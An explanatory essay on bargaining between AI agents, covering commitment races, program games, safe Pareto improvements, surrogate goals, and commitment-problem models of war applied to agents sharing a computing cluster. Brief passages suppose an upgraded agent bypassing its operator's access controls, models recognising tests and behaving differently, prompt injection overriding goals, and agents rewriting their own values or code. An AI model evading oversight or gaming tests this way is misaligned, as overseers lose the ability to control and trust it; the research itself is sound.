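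A worse fight makes committing less attractive but doesn't rule it out. If fighting left both sides with nothing, committing would be worthwhile for Alice only if p were above 0.6.

### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this incentive pushes agents to commit before they have thought enough. He considered agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such agents make threats whenever they expect to benefit, and they give in to credible threats, however unfair. Each agent therefore wants the other to take its commitment as given. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, unless both do it at once.

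Which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. If Alice commits on Monday and Bob commits on Tuesday without knowing that she has, Alice gains nothing by committing earlier.

In Kokotajlo's example of a disaster, two well-meaning AIs each decide to punish bullies, but one counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and go to war. In the cluster example with lemmas and forecasts, the two solutions differ by only five hours a night.

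Most threats between people don't end in ruin, but Kokotajlo argues that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, while an AI may only have to change its code. Reputation also restrains people, since a child who hands over lunch money once can expect the bully to come back, but it may restrain an AI less if the stakes of a single encounter are high enough. Kokotajlo described his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, though he later added that they had held up over time. His argument gives a reason why a race could happen, but it includes no estimate of how likely one is.

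Overlapping demands also don't have to lead to all-out war. A reader's comment on DiGiovanni's model proposes graded punishments. Each side commits to taking 51%, destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then destroys another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each round of punishment triggers a smaller one, and both sides end up with 47%.

That works well for a small overlap, but applying the same rule to Alice's 50 and Bob's 70 gives Alice 10 units and Bob 30, which is no more in total than the fight would have left. Similarly, within days of publishing *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and kept only the claim that the proposed solution stops a small overlap from escalating.

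### Programs that read each other

Alice might do better with a conditional commitment, one whose terms depend on what Bob has committed to. Tennenholtz formalized this idea in 2004. In his model, each player submits a computer program that takes the other program's code as input and then chooses that player's move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

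In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024) illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In the ordinary game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

Now suppose both submit a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The two texts match, so both cooperate and get 2. If Alice switches to a program that always defects, the texts no longer match, so Bob's CliqueBot defects and she gets 1. Neither player has to trust the other or care about the other's welfare. CliqueBot only compares text, so it also avoids the endless loop of two programs simulating each other. But a single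 extra space in Bob's copy would make both programs defect.

The prisoner's dilemma has only one sensible way to cooperate. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show how programs can clash when there are several. Two assistants have to agree on a slot for a meeting, and there is no meeting if they choose different slots:

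| Both choose | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

Alice might expect Bob to submit a program that gives way only when it has to, choosing Slot 1 if her code is "always Slot 1" and Slot 2 otherwise. This is reasonable to expect because the program avoids a clash with a stubborn opponent and takes advantage of a soft one. Her best reply is "always Slot 1", which earns her 3. Even if she thinks Bob might submit "always Slot 2" instead, "always Slot 1" is better for her than conceding Slot 2 as long as she puts the chance of the flexible program above 1/3. If Bob reasons the same way about her, they submit "always Slot 1" and "always Slot 2", and there is no meeting.

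Submitting the flexible programs wouldn't have helped. Each would have detected that the other would not insist on a slot unconditionally, then insisted on its own owner's favourite slot, and both would have missed the meeting. Agents can make better deals by reading each other's code, but they still have to choose their own programs before they know which programs they will face.

### Keeping the demands and changing the fight

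In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer suggested looking for ways to make a failure to agree less harmful, rather than getting the agents to agree on a fair division. They looked for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how the agents bargain that leave no agent worse off, whatever strategies they started with, and make at least one better off in some cases.

In the demand game, Alice and Bob could each add a clause to their programs. If both programs contain the clause and the demands clash, as 50 and 70 do, they simulate the fight instead of having it, and the winner takes all 100 units. Each still has an even chance of winning, so each expects 50 units from a clash instead of 20. If the demands are compatible, the clause changes nothing.

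This assumes that the clause doesn't affect the demands. Suppose Bob thinks that Alice is equally likely to be committed to 50 or to give way to whatever he asks. The table shows what he can expect to get:

| Bob's demand | Alice is committed to 50 | Alice gives way | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, with or without the clause | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70, without the clause | 20 | 70 | 45 |
| 70, with the clause | 50 | 70 | 60 |

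The clause leads Bob to ask for 70 units instead of 50, because he no longer loses anything in a clash. If Alice gives way, she gets 30 units instead of 50. Insurance has the same problem when it makes the people it covers more careless.

So Alice will want assurance that the clause hasn't raised Bob's demand. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, distinguishes two versions of this condition. Participation independence requires Bob to make the same demand whether or not Alice has adopted the clause. Foreknowledge independence requires him to make the demand he would have made if he had known all along that she wouldn't adopt it. If the Bob in the table demanded 70 from everyone, with or without the clause, he would meet the first condition but fail the second, because he would have demanded only 50 if he hadn't been counting on the clause.

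According to DiGiovanni, some researchers consider the second condition important, though the exact argument for it is less clear. The example suggests one reason. Once Bob has fixed his demand at 70, Alice still does better with the clause than without it. But if she is the kind of agent that gives way, she would have been better off if nobody had thought of the clause.

### Giving the threat a different target

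A surrogate goal is another safe Pareto improvement, or nearly one. An agent builds its successor to care about something the agent doesn't care about, so that others will threaten that instead of what the agent values.

Suppose Bob threatens to wipe Alice's archive unless she gives him 20 units of computing time. Alice would lose the equivalent of 40 units if he wiped it, and doing so would take Bob effort worth 10 units. Alice replaces herself with a successor that minds losing a certain meaningless file as much as it minds losing the archive. Deleting the file would take Bob effort worth only 9 units. If the successor gives in to either threat 60% of the time, Bob expects to gain 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 units by threatening the archive and 8.4 by threatening the file, so he threatens the file. Measured by Alice's original goal, her expected loss falls from 28 units to 12, because when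 the successor refuses, Bob deletes something she never cared about.

The successor has to concede exactly as often as Alice would have. If it conceded less often to threats against the file, Bob would go back to threatening the archive. If it conceded more often, he would have a reason to ask for more.

An agent with a fixed goal can have reason to accept this new goal because it protects the old one. According to DiGiovanni's agenda, the agent doesn't have to change its preferences broadly. It can adopt a policy of responding to threats against the file as if they were threats against the archive. But if the agent fixes its demands before adding the surrogate, it can set them knowing that nothing it values will be at risk, and Bob will have reason to refuse the substitution.

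### What renegotiation can guarantee

Agents can fail to adopt a safe improvement that would benefit them all if they insist on different ones. Alice might agree to an even lottery while Bob agrees only to one that reflects his better chances in a real fight. They would then have to bargain over which lottery should replace the fight. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution based on renegotiation programs. Each of these contains a default program, which is whatever the agent would have submitted anyway, and works as follows:

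1. It checks whether the other side has also submitted a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default.
2. It works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
3. Each side names a set of outcomes that it would accept instead, all of them at least as good for both agents as the default result. The set may depend on the other side's program.
4. If the two sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome there improves on for both. If they don't, the default result stands.

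In the meeting example, the defaults "always Slot 1" and "always Slot 2" give both agents 0. If both list Slot 3 as acceptable, they meet then and get 1 each.

The main theorem concerns the payoff each agent would get from the Pareto-optimal outcome it likes least. For Alice that outcome is Slot 2, for Bob it is Slot 1, and the payoff is 1 in both cases. Under the theorem's assumptions, neither agent loses anything in expectation by widening its set enough to guarantee both of them these payoffs. If both agents do so, each gets at least 1, even if they disagree about what is fair or guess each other's programs incorrectly.

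Alice's offer of Slot 3 gives Bob 1, exactly what he would get by conceding Slot 1, so he gains nothing by refusing to concede. If she offered him more than that after a clash, he would have a reason to hold out for it. For the same reason, the guarantee can't be higher without stronger assumptions, and under some beliefs the agents get only this minimum.

The guarantee helps an agent only if fighting would leave it worse off than its worst Pareto-optimal outcome. Macé and colleagues describe two countries disputing a territory worth 100, where each side would lose 50 in a war. The worst Pareto-optimal outcome for either country is to get none of the territory but avoid war, so the guarantee spares each of them the loss of 50. In the earlier example of the 100 units of computing time, the worst Pareto-optimal outcome is also to get nothing, but fighting already gives each agent 20. The guarantee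 adds nothing there, so this kind of renegotiation can leave a wasteful conflict as it was.

The theorem requires each agent to know the other's utilities and to be able to read its program exactly. It also requires that neither agent's choice of program influence the other's. The rule that picks from the overlap must not leave anyone worse off when the agents add mutually better options. When an agent expects to do equally well with a larger set and a smaller one, it must choose the larger. Each agent must also be certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

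In their July 2024 summary of the result, Macé and colleagues called the assumptions about beliefs "mild", reasoning that punishing an agent for its willingness to renegotiate would gain the punisher nothing. DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda, however, lists these assumptions among the things still to be examined. One objection is that Bob may respond to something cruder than the fine details of Alice's program. For example, he might bargain harder against anyone who renegotiates at all.

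The agenda credits the other objection, which is to the algorithm itself, to Lukas Finnveden. Alice's program makes its fallback offer no matter how much the other side's renegotiation program demands. Bob can therefore refuse everything except his favourite slot at little risk, since he still gets Slot 3 if that fails. DiGiovanni says that the algorithm "should be reworked" so that Alice makes the offer only if Bob hasn't bargained harder because of it. He expects the fix to be straightforward but hasn't yet confirmed it formally. The idea behind the theorem may well hold, but the published version shouldn't count as a settled guarantee.

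### Before and after the programs are known

The 2024 theorem assumes that both agents choose their programs at the same time. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* drops that assumption and divides the interaction at a time T, the first moment when each agent knows exactly which program the other has committed to.

After T, the programs bargain by reporting their demands and what each side will do if talks fail. The result is either a division or a clash. In one sample program, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept this. Otherwise she accepts no less than 50%, and fights if they disagree.

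Before T, an agent can act in three ways. It can bind itself, either to one program or to a partial restriction such as handing its later decisions to a particular successor. It can open or close a channel through which it learns about the other agent's commitments. Or it can prepare by thinking longer or developing better ways to prove what it has committed to. Closing her channel can help Alice because Bob gains from an early demand only if it influences her. If he can see that she can't learn of the demand, he has less reason to make it, though there is a risk that he closes his channel too.

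The model still makes some large simplifications. Only two agents interact, so reputation has no effect. It assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information, which the political scientist James Fearon identified as one cause of war. It also leaves out the choices of the AIs' developers.

Game theorists would usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is the best reply to what the other actually does. *AI Mediators* (2025), for example, treats the choice of which agent to deploy as a game and uses this standard. DiGiovanni, in *Taboo "equilibrium"*, argues that this standard assumes too much here, because an agent may have a reason not to find out what the other is doing.

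Suppose Alice has registered her program on a server that Bob can inspect. If he looks, he will probably adjust to what he sees, so she gains by adding a line that demands more from anyone who looked. Say the line demands 75 units, which leaves Bob 25 if he looks and accepts. If he instead commits to demanding 60 without looking, he gets 60 if her program gives way and 20 from the fight if it doesn't. Committing without looking is therefore better for him on average if he thinks her program has more than a 1/8 chance of giving way.

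Bob could instead avoid reading Alice's program and add a rule to his own that lowers his demand whenever their demands clash. Alice can exploit that too, by demanding more from any program with such a rule. A renegotiation program is harder to exploit because it offers the gentler outcome only if the other side demands what it would have demanded without that offer.

One reply is that clever agents will predict each other's choices correctly without observing them. They may have long records of each other's past behaviour, or may reason so similarly that each can work out the other's choice from its own. DiGiovanni answers that past dealings may have involved much lower stakes, and that an agent's beliefs about others will have changed since. Two agents can also accept the same theory of rational choice and still model the situation differently. He doesn't claim that clashes are inevitable,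 or even that risking one is rational.

His case against assuming equilibrium is convincing for a first encounter with high stakes, where the agents have little relevant evidence about each other. It is weaker for agents that bargain every night over a computing cluster. Another drawback of dropping the assumption is that a forecast of the outcome then depends on what the agents believe about each other, and the model explains little about where those beliefs come from.

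### What an AI can prove today

Some conditional commitments are already possible. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out a transaction when certain conditions hold. Alice could lock up a deposit that goes to Bob if she breaks a promise, provided that the contract can detect the breach. The contract controls only the deposit, so she could still break the promise if she would gain more than the deposit by doing so.

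Developers can also put hard limits in the ordinary software around a model. Alice might pass every offer through a few lines of code that reject any price below 50, and a server that both sides trust could show Bob that the code is running. This is fairly close to the programs in the theory. But Alice's owner could switch her off or run a second agent without the limit, so the proof would have to cover the owner's actions too.

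Proving anything about the model itself is much harder. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, and nobody can read a policy from them the way Bob can read "always Slot 1". He could run a copy on thousands of test offers, but that would not prove how it would respond to the next one, and the model might recognise the tests and behave differently. A goal that exists only in a prompt gives even less assurance, because prompt injection could override it. Retraining could also undo anything Bob had verified.

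Safe improvements are especially hard to verify because they depend on counterfactuals. Alice has to verify both what Bob demands and that he would have demanded the same if she had refused the clause. DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal might avoid part of this problem. If Bob could check that Alice had changed her successor's goal and handed over all the bargaining to it, he might not need to check each hypothetical demand. But he would still need a way to verify the successor's goal. In the two-phase model, AIs might develop ways to do this, including interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside an AI system.

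In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that the other side can verify afterwards. In one version, the agents' delegates play a substitute game, and a mapping chosen beforehand turns the game's result into a real outcome. This should be easier to check than a hypothetical, because the other side can compare the result with the promise. However, Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that in some settings even deciding whether a safe improvement exists is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly.

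There is little evidence yet on how current models handle such choices. In April 2026, DiGiovanni reported from informal experience that models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe improvements, even when given plenty of background material. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a first round of tests of whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out these improvements, and says that very limited capacity is holding the work back.

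Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. A company might forbid its AI to change its own values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against losing control of it. But as DiGiovanni points out, the rule would also stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when no human could be reached.

### When the loser denies the result

An agent can adopt any of these clauses without thinking it legitimate, just as it can adopt a one-off division. If Bob rejects the simulated fight, Alice's program treats him as it would have before. An agent that accepts the clause but then refuses to abide by the result is a more serious problem.

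In the simulated fight, the winner takes all 100 units and the loser gets nothing. A real fight would still give the loser 20 on average. So if Bob loses the simulation and cares only about computing time, he does better by declaring it meaningless and attacking. The clause prevents a real fight only if it still binds Bob after he has lost.

They could make the arrangement less dependent on that by changing how they divide the prize. If the winner took 75 units and the loser 25, each would still expect 50 beforehand. As long as a real fight was worth less than 25 units to the loser, it would get more by accepting the result than by fighting. The agreement would then be self-enforcing, even for an agent that gave the simulation no authority.

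## One side is about to become stronger

A change in strength could undo the 75/25 split between Alice and Bob. If Bob loses the simulation in March and doubles his computing power in April, he has a reason to reopen the dispute. Alice can foresee this in March, while she is still his equal, and may decide to fight him then.

### Why not settle?

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight when war is wasteful and both sides should prefer to agree on its likely result in advance. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20 and give each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 on average to each side, so both would prefer any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31.

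Fearon considered three reasons why the two states might still fight. One is that they have private information and a reason to lie about it. If both states were certain of victory, each would value the war at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy them both. They could compare evidence, but each benefits from exaggerating its strength, and sharing honest evidence can help the enemy too much. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan could have corrected the Russians only by explaining how it planned to win, which would have made the plan less likely to work.

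Another reason is that the states can't commit to a deal. They may agree about the odds and see a deal that benefits them both, but one state will have a reason to break it later, and nobody can stop that state from doing so.

The last explanation is that the stakes may be indivisible, as when two princes want the same throne. Fearon thought this was the weakest of the three, because states can usually add payments, take turns or draw lots. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) went further and argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. A war over a throne is already a lottery, but a destructive one, so both sides would prefer a simulated fight like Alice and Bob's if they could rely on the loser to accept the result.

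Agents that could read each other's code might have no private information, but they would still have the commitment problem. Powell doubts that private information explains long wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and by then the fighters usually know each other's strength well. Better information sometimes makes war more likely. Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned what Hitler wanted.

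### Ten nights on the cluster

Suppose Forecast and Prover know everything about each other, and their cluster will close after ten more nights, counting tonight. Each night is worth 1 unit. Either agent can start a fight for control of the cluster. The winner gets all the remaining nights, but fighting reduces each side's payoff by a tenth of the value of those nights. Tonight each agent would win with probability 0.5. Tomorrow Prover moves to faster hardware, which permanently raises its chance of winning to 0.8.

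| | Fight tonight | Fight tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Units at stake | 10 | 9 |
| Prover expects | 5 − 1 = 4 | 7.2 − 0.9 = 6.3 |
| Forecast expects | 5 − 1 = 4 | 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9 |

If Forecast waits, it can get at most the 1 unit available tonight. From tomorrow, Prover can secure 6.3 units by fighting, so it won't accept less, and that leaves at most 2.7 for Forecast. Waiting is therefore worth at most 3.7 units to Forecast, while fighting tonight is worth 4, so Forecast fights.

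Both agents could have done better if Forecast had taken tonight's unit and 3.5 of the later ones, for a total of 4.5, and left Prover the other 5.5. Prover would promise this split tonight. But Forecast can predict that Prover would break the promise tomorrow, when fighting would give it an expected 6.3 units instead of 5.5.

Forecast might not even get the 2.7. In Fearon's model, the rising side makes the demands and leaves the other side only what it could expect from a fight, which here is 0.9. Forecast could try to prevent this by locking in a demand for tomorrow, but Prover would rather fight than concede more than 2.7, so waiting would still be worse for Forecast than fighting now.

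Neither agent has misjudged the other, and Prover may have no plan to attack. Fearon points out that the declining side in such a case fights because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the other side is stronger, not because it fears a later attack.

### How big a shift causes a fight

Powell turned this reasoning into a general condition. Let M₁ be what the rising side can secure by fighting, M₂ what the other side can secure, and V the total value of everything still to be divided. The rising side can't credibly leave itself less than it could secure by fighting in the next period, so the most it can offer today is V − δM₁(t+1), where δ is the weight that the agents give to the next period. The other side fights if M₂ is greater than that. Subtracting M₁(t) from both sides and rearranging gives:

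δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > V − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side is the growth in the rising side's power over one period. The right side is the surplus, or what the two sides would save by not fighting. In the cluster example, δ is 1 and the growth (6.3 − 4 = 2.3) exceeds the surplus (10 − 8 = 2), so there is a fight. If the new hardware raised Prover's chance only to 0.75, Prover could secure 5.85 tomorrow. Forecast could then get up to 4.15 by waiting, and a peaceful deal would be possible.

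The same condition also covers cases without upgrades. If striking first gives an advantage, an agent that keeps talking lets the other side strike first, which shifts power towards that side. Power can also shift because of what the agents are bargaining over. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it didn't trust Stalin not to use them to press for more.

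Concessions of this kind don't have to end in war. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which each small piece of territory makes its new owner slightly stronger. The rising side keeps asking for a little more, the other side always finds conceding as good as fighting, and they never go to war. But a piece that sharply raises its new owner's chance of winning, such as a mountain pass, can lead to war. Powell calculates that if a fight destroys a fraction d of the prize, that chance must jump by at least d / (1 − d) to guarantee a war between patient states. If the fight destroys a fifth of the prize, the minimum jump is 25 percentage points.

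The historical evidence is only suggestive. German leaders in 1914 accepted a serious risk of war partly because they feared Russia's growing power, but Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory doesn't adequately explain how fighting resolves the commitment problem. The cluster example avoids this difficulty only by assuming that one fight settles everything.

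Fearon and Powell were writing about states, so applying their results to AI agents is an analogy. Their arithmetic still applies if the agents can fight and can't commit to keeping a deal. The 2026 two-phase model of AI bargaining assumes this problem doesn't arise. Sudden jumps in strength may be more common among software agents than among states. An army takes years to grow, but an owner can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the choice of model affected prices in Project Deal.

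### Why election losers comply

Elections create a similar problem, because the winner controls the government and could use it to ensure it wins again. Yet losers in many countries accept the result. Przeworski's *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* explains how losers could accept the result even if the country chose its rulers by tossing a coin.

Suppose the winner of each toss gets 70 units for a term and the loser gets 30, and each term counts for 90% as much as the one before. A party that has just lost a fair toss expects 30 units now and an average of 50 in each later term, for a weighted total of 480. If it rebels, it has an even chance of taking all 100 units in every term, which is worth 500, but it loses 100 in the fighting, leaving 400. It therefore does better to wait for the next toss. The winner also has a reason to hold that toss, because the loser would rebel if the winner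 didn't.

This is a self-enforcing agreement, but it breaks down if the winner rigs the coin too heavily. If the loser had only a 10% chance of winning each later toss, it would get 336 by complying and 400 by rebelling. In this example, the loser needs at least a 28% chance in each toss for complying to be as good as rebelling.

Real elections add information because the vote count is a rough guide to who would win a fight. Przeworski accepts that this guide fails once force depends on professional armies and technology instead of the number of people on each side. It would also fail for AI agents if they had one vote each but very different amounts of hardware.

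Some of his data fit the account. Democracies were more likely to fall when one party held more than two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, which is when losers have least to hope for. Wealth mattered far more. When he wrote, no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1976. In *Democracy as an equilibrium*, Przeworski (2005) explains this with a model in which parties in rich countries have too much to lose by turning against democracy. These are patterns across countries, so they don't prove that losers make the calculation.

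None of this requires a party to value elections. Przeworski says he knows of no evidence that taking part in a vote makes people feel bound by the result and therefore obey it.

His account requires a credible threat of rebellion, and in a larger group the members may have to rebel together. The political scientist Barry Weingast analysed this as a coordination problem in the 1990s. Suppose Prover starts taking 10 of Archive's hours every night. Archive and Forecast can lock Prover out if they both act, but if only one acts, the attempt fails and the agent that tried ends up worse off. Archive will act only if it expects Forecast to join. Forecast may join because it could be the next victim, or it may stay out because Prover offers it half of the stolen hours. The same three agents, with the same goals, could either lock Prover out or let it keep taking Archive's hours.

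Written rules help here even if nobody respects them for their own sake. If everyone knows in advance which act should trigger the lockout, each member has more reason to expect the others to respond. A fixed date for a vote works well because every member can see whether the vote took place. Written rules protect much less against a member that takes one extra hour a week and disputes the logs.

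Payoffs leave out losers' consent, which is the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision as legitimate. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, ran an experiment with 181 online participants on questions such as raising the minimum wage. An AI interviewer recorded people talking about their lives and opinions, and some participants then explored a map of others' views and listened to clips of their experiences. Everyone saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had used the map rated the decisions as more legitimate and reported more trust, although they weren't consistently more willing to engage with the other side.

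The experiment measured what people said about the decisions, and the participants lost nothing by accepting them, so it can't show whether people would give up power for the same reason. It does identify a mechanism that works only on members who care how a decision was made.

### A member that complies only while it pays

In Przeworski's coin-toss country, even an agent that places no value on the arrangement itself complies, because it may win next time and would lose a lot by rebelling. Weingast's lockout also gets such an agent to comply. But the other members have to make sure that the agent still has a chance of winning and would still lose a lot by rebelling.

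They don't hold in the ten-night example. A party that loses an election can wait for a better result, but Forecast's position only gets worse, and its threat to fight will be weak after tomorrow. Prover's good record so far doesn't guarantee that it will behave well later.

This leaves Prover worse off too. Suppose it could promise Forecast tonight's unit and 3.1 of the later ones. Forecast would have 4.1 units and wouldn't fight, and Prover would have 5.9 instead of 4. Prover would give up 0.4 units tomorrow by keeping the promise, so it would keep it if its utility function counted a broken promise as a loss of more than 0.4 units. A fairly slight concern for the agreement would therefore prevent the fight, provided Forecast could verify that Prover had this concern.

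So Prover, which cares only about lemmas, has a reason to make itself care a little about its promises tonight, because it would then complete more lemmas. It could try changing its own code or handing control to a successor that both agents had designed. Either way, Forecast would need proof that Prover couldn't reverse the change after the upgrade.

### Spreading out the shift

If Prover can't be trusted to compensate Forecast later, it could give Forecast more now. The cluster provides only 1 unit tonight, but if Prover also had credits that Forecast valued at more than 0.3 units, handing them over would make waiting worthwhile for Forecast. This is the simplest solution, and it fails only when the side that is growing stronger has nothing else to give.

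Prover could also become stronger in stages. Suppose it installs half of the new hardware tomorrow, raising its chance of winning to 0.65, and the rest a night later, raising it to 0.8. If Forecast makes the offers, it can ask for all of tonight, all of tomorrow and 2.4 of the last eight units. That gives it 4.4 units in total, so it has no reason to fight tonight. Prover accepts this tomorrow because it will get 5.6 units over the last eight nights, more than the 4.95 it would expect from fighting then. By delaying part of its upgrade, Prover gets 5.6 units instead of the 4 it would expect from a fight tonight.

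But once tonight passes peacefully, Prover would do better to install everything at once and secure 6.3. The plan therefore works only if Forecast can check the hardware or keep half of it locked away. It also depends on who makes the offers. If Prover made them, it would leave Forecast only 2.25 from tomorrow onwards, which is what Forecast would get from a fight then, so Forecast would again prefer to fight tonight.

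The rising side might also permanently give up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that this can be in its own interest. European states that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and he interprets this diplomatic custom as a way to reduce the rivals' incentive to attack. For the cluster, Prover could give Forecast enough of the new hardware that Prover's own chance stays at 0.75. Hardware suits this better than software, because Prover could keep a copy of any program it handed over.

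### Shares that follow power

The agents could agree to divide each night according to their current odds of winning a fight, instead of fixing the shares for all ten nights. Prover would then have no reason to break the agreement after the upgrade, because it would get 80% of each remaining night, or 7.2 units in total, compared with 6.3 from a fight.

However, Forecast can predict those shares. It would get 0.5 units tonight and 0.2 on each of the other nights, a total of 2.3, but it can get 4 by fighting now. With these costs, the rule prevents a fight tonight only if Prover's later chance is no higher than about 0.61. The rule therefore suits slow changes in power, or changes that may reverse.

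The agents would also have to measure power without fighting. Each would have a reason to overstate its own power or to spend machine-hours increasing it, as with fallbacks. Przeworski adds that no contract can cover every situation. If the stronger side decides everything the contract leaves open, it can use those decisions to weaken the other side further. He thinks this is why rival parties take turns in office instead of permanently fixing their shares by strength.

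### Outside enforcement

A third party that punished broken promises would solve the problem. In Fearon's account, states fight because no such authority exists, but a company that runs a computing cluster can cut off an agent's access. To protect the deal that gives Forecast 4.1 units, the company would need to threaten Prover with a loss of just over 0.4 units. If the company caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be more than 0.8. An even split of every night would require a larger penalty, because Prover would give up 1.8 units by keeping to it.

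The operator has to remain willing to act on a violation, and Forecast has to believe tonight that it will. An operator that earns more from Prover's lemmas might decide tomorrow that the violation was minor. It could also use its position to take hours from both agents, so they would need some way to hold it to its promises.

Above all, the operator has to stay stronger than Prover. If the upgrade also lets Prover bypass the access controls, the threat of a penalty will not work after tomorrow, and Forecast will again have to compare 3.7 with 4.

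## Two agents merge into one

Forecast and Prover would not need a powerful operator if Prover no longer existed as a separate agent when the faster hardware arrived. Tonight they would build a third agent, give it their machines and their claims on the cluster, and shut down. This successor's goal would combine lemmas and forecasts. It could later give Forecast's work the 3.5 units that Prover could not credibly promise, because it would have no separate goal that breaking the promise would serve.

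### From trade to merger

Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, begins with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides information from the other. Merging avoids some of these problems but adds agency costs, because the merged company's managers have interests of their own.

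Dai suggested that two AIs could merge without the agency costs. They would build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and assets to it. They would have to check it only once, while building it, which he thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If he was right, a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily into one. Agents that could rewrite their own goals might instead stay separate and all adopt the combined utility function. Someone, perhaps a trusted third party, would still have to verify the change, and Dai noted that the last two groups might have nobody left to do it.

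The blogger Scott Alexander later described the same bargain between an AI that wants paperclips and an AI from another galaxy that wants thumbtacks. LessWrong's *Values handshakes* quotes the passage, in which both AIs agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war. They rewrite themselves as a successor that wants paperclips and thumbtacks "in a 60-40 mix". Alexander saw two advantages over a treaty that divides the universe. The successor can use each resource for whichever goal it suits best, and no third party can play one side off against the other.

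Suppose there are 100 iron planets and 100 copper ones. An iron planet yields three units of paperclips or one of thumbtacks, and a copper planet yields one of paperclips or three of thumbtacks. If a treaty gives each AI half of each kind and they don't trade, one makes 200 units of paperclips and the other makes 200 of thumbtacks. A successor that weights paperclips at 0.6 and thumbtacks at 0.4 uses all the iron for paperclips and all the copper for thumbtacks, and makes 300 units of each. The AIs could get the same result by trading under the treaty, but they would have to negotiate the trade and keep enforcing it.

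### Why a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under fairly weak conditions, a group's utility function has to be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. His theorem assumes that:

- each member ranks lotteries by expected utility;
- the group, or here the successor, does so too;
- everyone uses the same probabilities;
- whenever every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the successor is also indifferent.

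The successor's utility must then be w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices. If the successor also favours any change that benefits one agent without harming the other, both weights can be positive.

Another formula can make the successor choose a deal that both agents like less than an available alternative. Suppose two agents want as much as possible of an 11-unit resource, and splitting it wastes one unit. A successor that multiplied the agents' shares would score an even split at 5 × 5 = 25 and a coin toss for the whole resource at zero, because one agent gets nothing however the coin lands. But both agents would prefer the toss, which is worth 5.5 units to each. Nash's rule avoids this mistake because it multiplies the agents' expected gains and treats the toss as one more possible deal. A weighted sum with equal weights also avoids it, scoring the toss at 5.5 and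 the split at 5.

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. A successor that gives one agent a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0 satisfies the four conditions listed above, though no agent would agree to accept a weight of 0.

### When unequal weights give one agent everything

Now suppose a successor has to divide 10 units between two agents, each of which values every unit equally. If the first agent gets x units, the successor's score is

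w₁x + w₂(10 − x) = 10w₂ + (w₁ − w₂)x

If w₁ is even slightly larger than w₂, the score rises with x until the first agent has all 10 units. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, giving the first agent everything scores 5.1 and an even split scores 5. With equal weights, every division scores 5, so the successor has no reason to choose one over another. The designers could tell it to break ties in favour of an even split, but a tiny error in the weights would remove the tie, and the instruction would no longer apply.

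This is the flat-frontier problem. The frontier is the set of Pareto-optimal outcomes, plotted with one agent's utility on each axis, and here it is a straight line. Alexander's example has this problem if the planets are all alike and each AI wants as many items as possible. The successor with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would then make only paperclips, so the thumbtack AI would do better to fight for its 40% chance, as long as the fighting didn't destroy too much.

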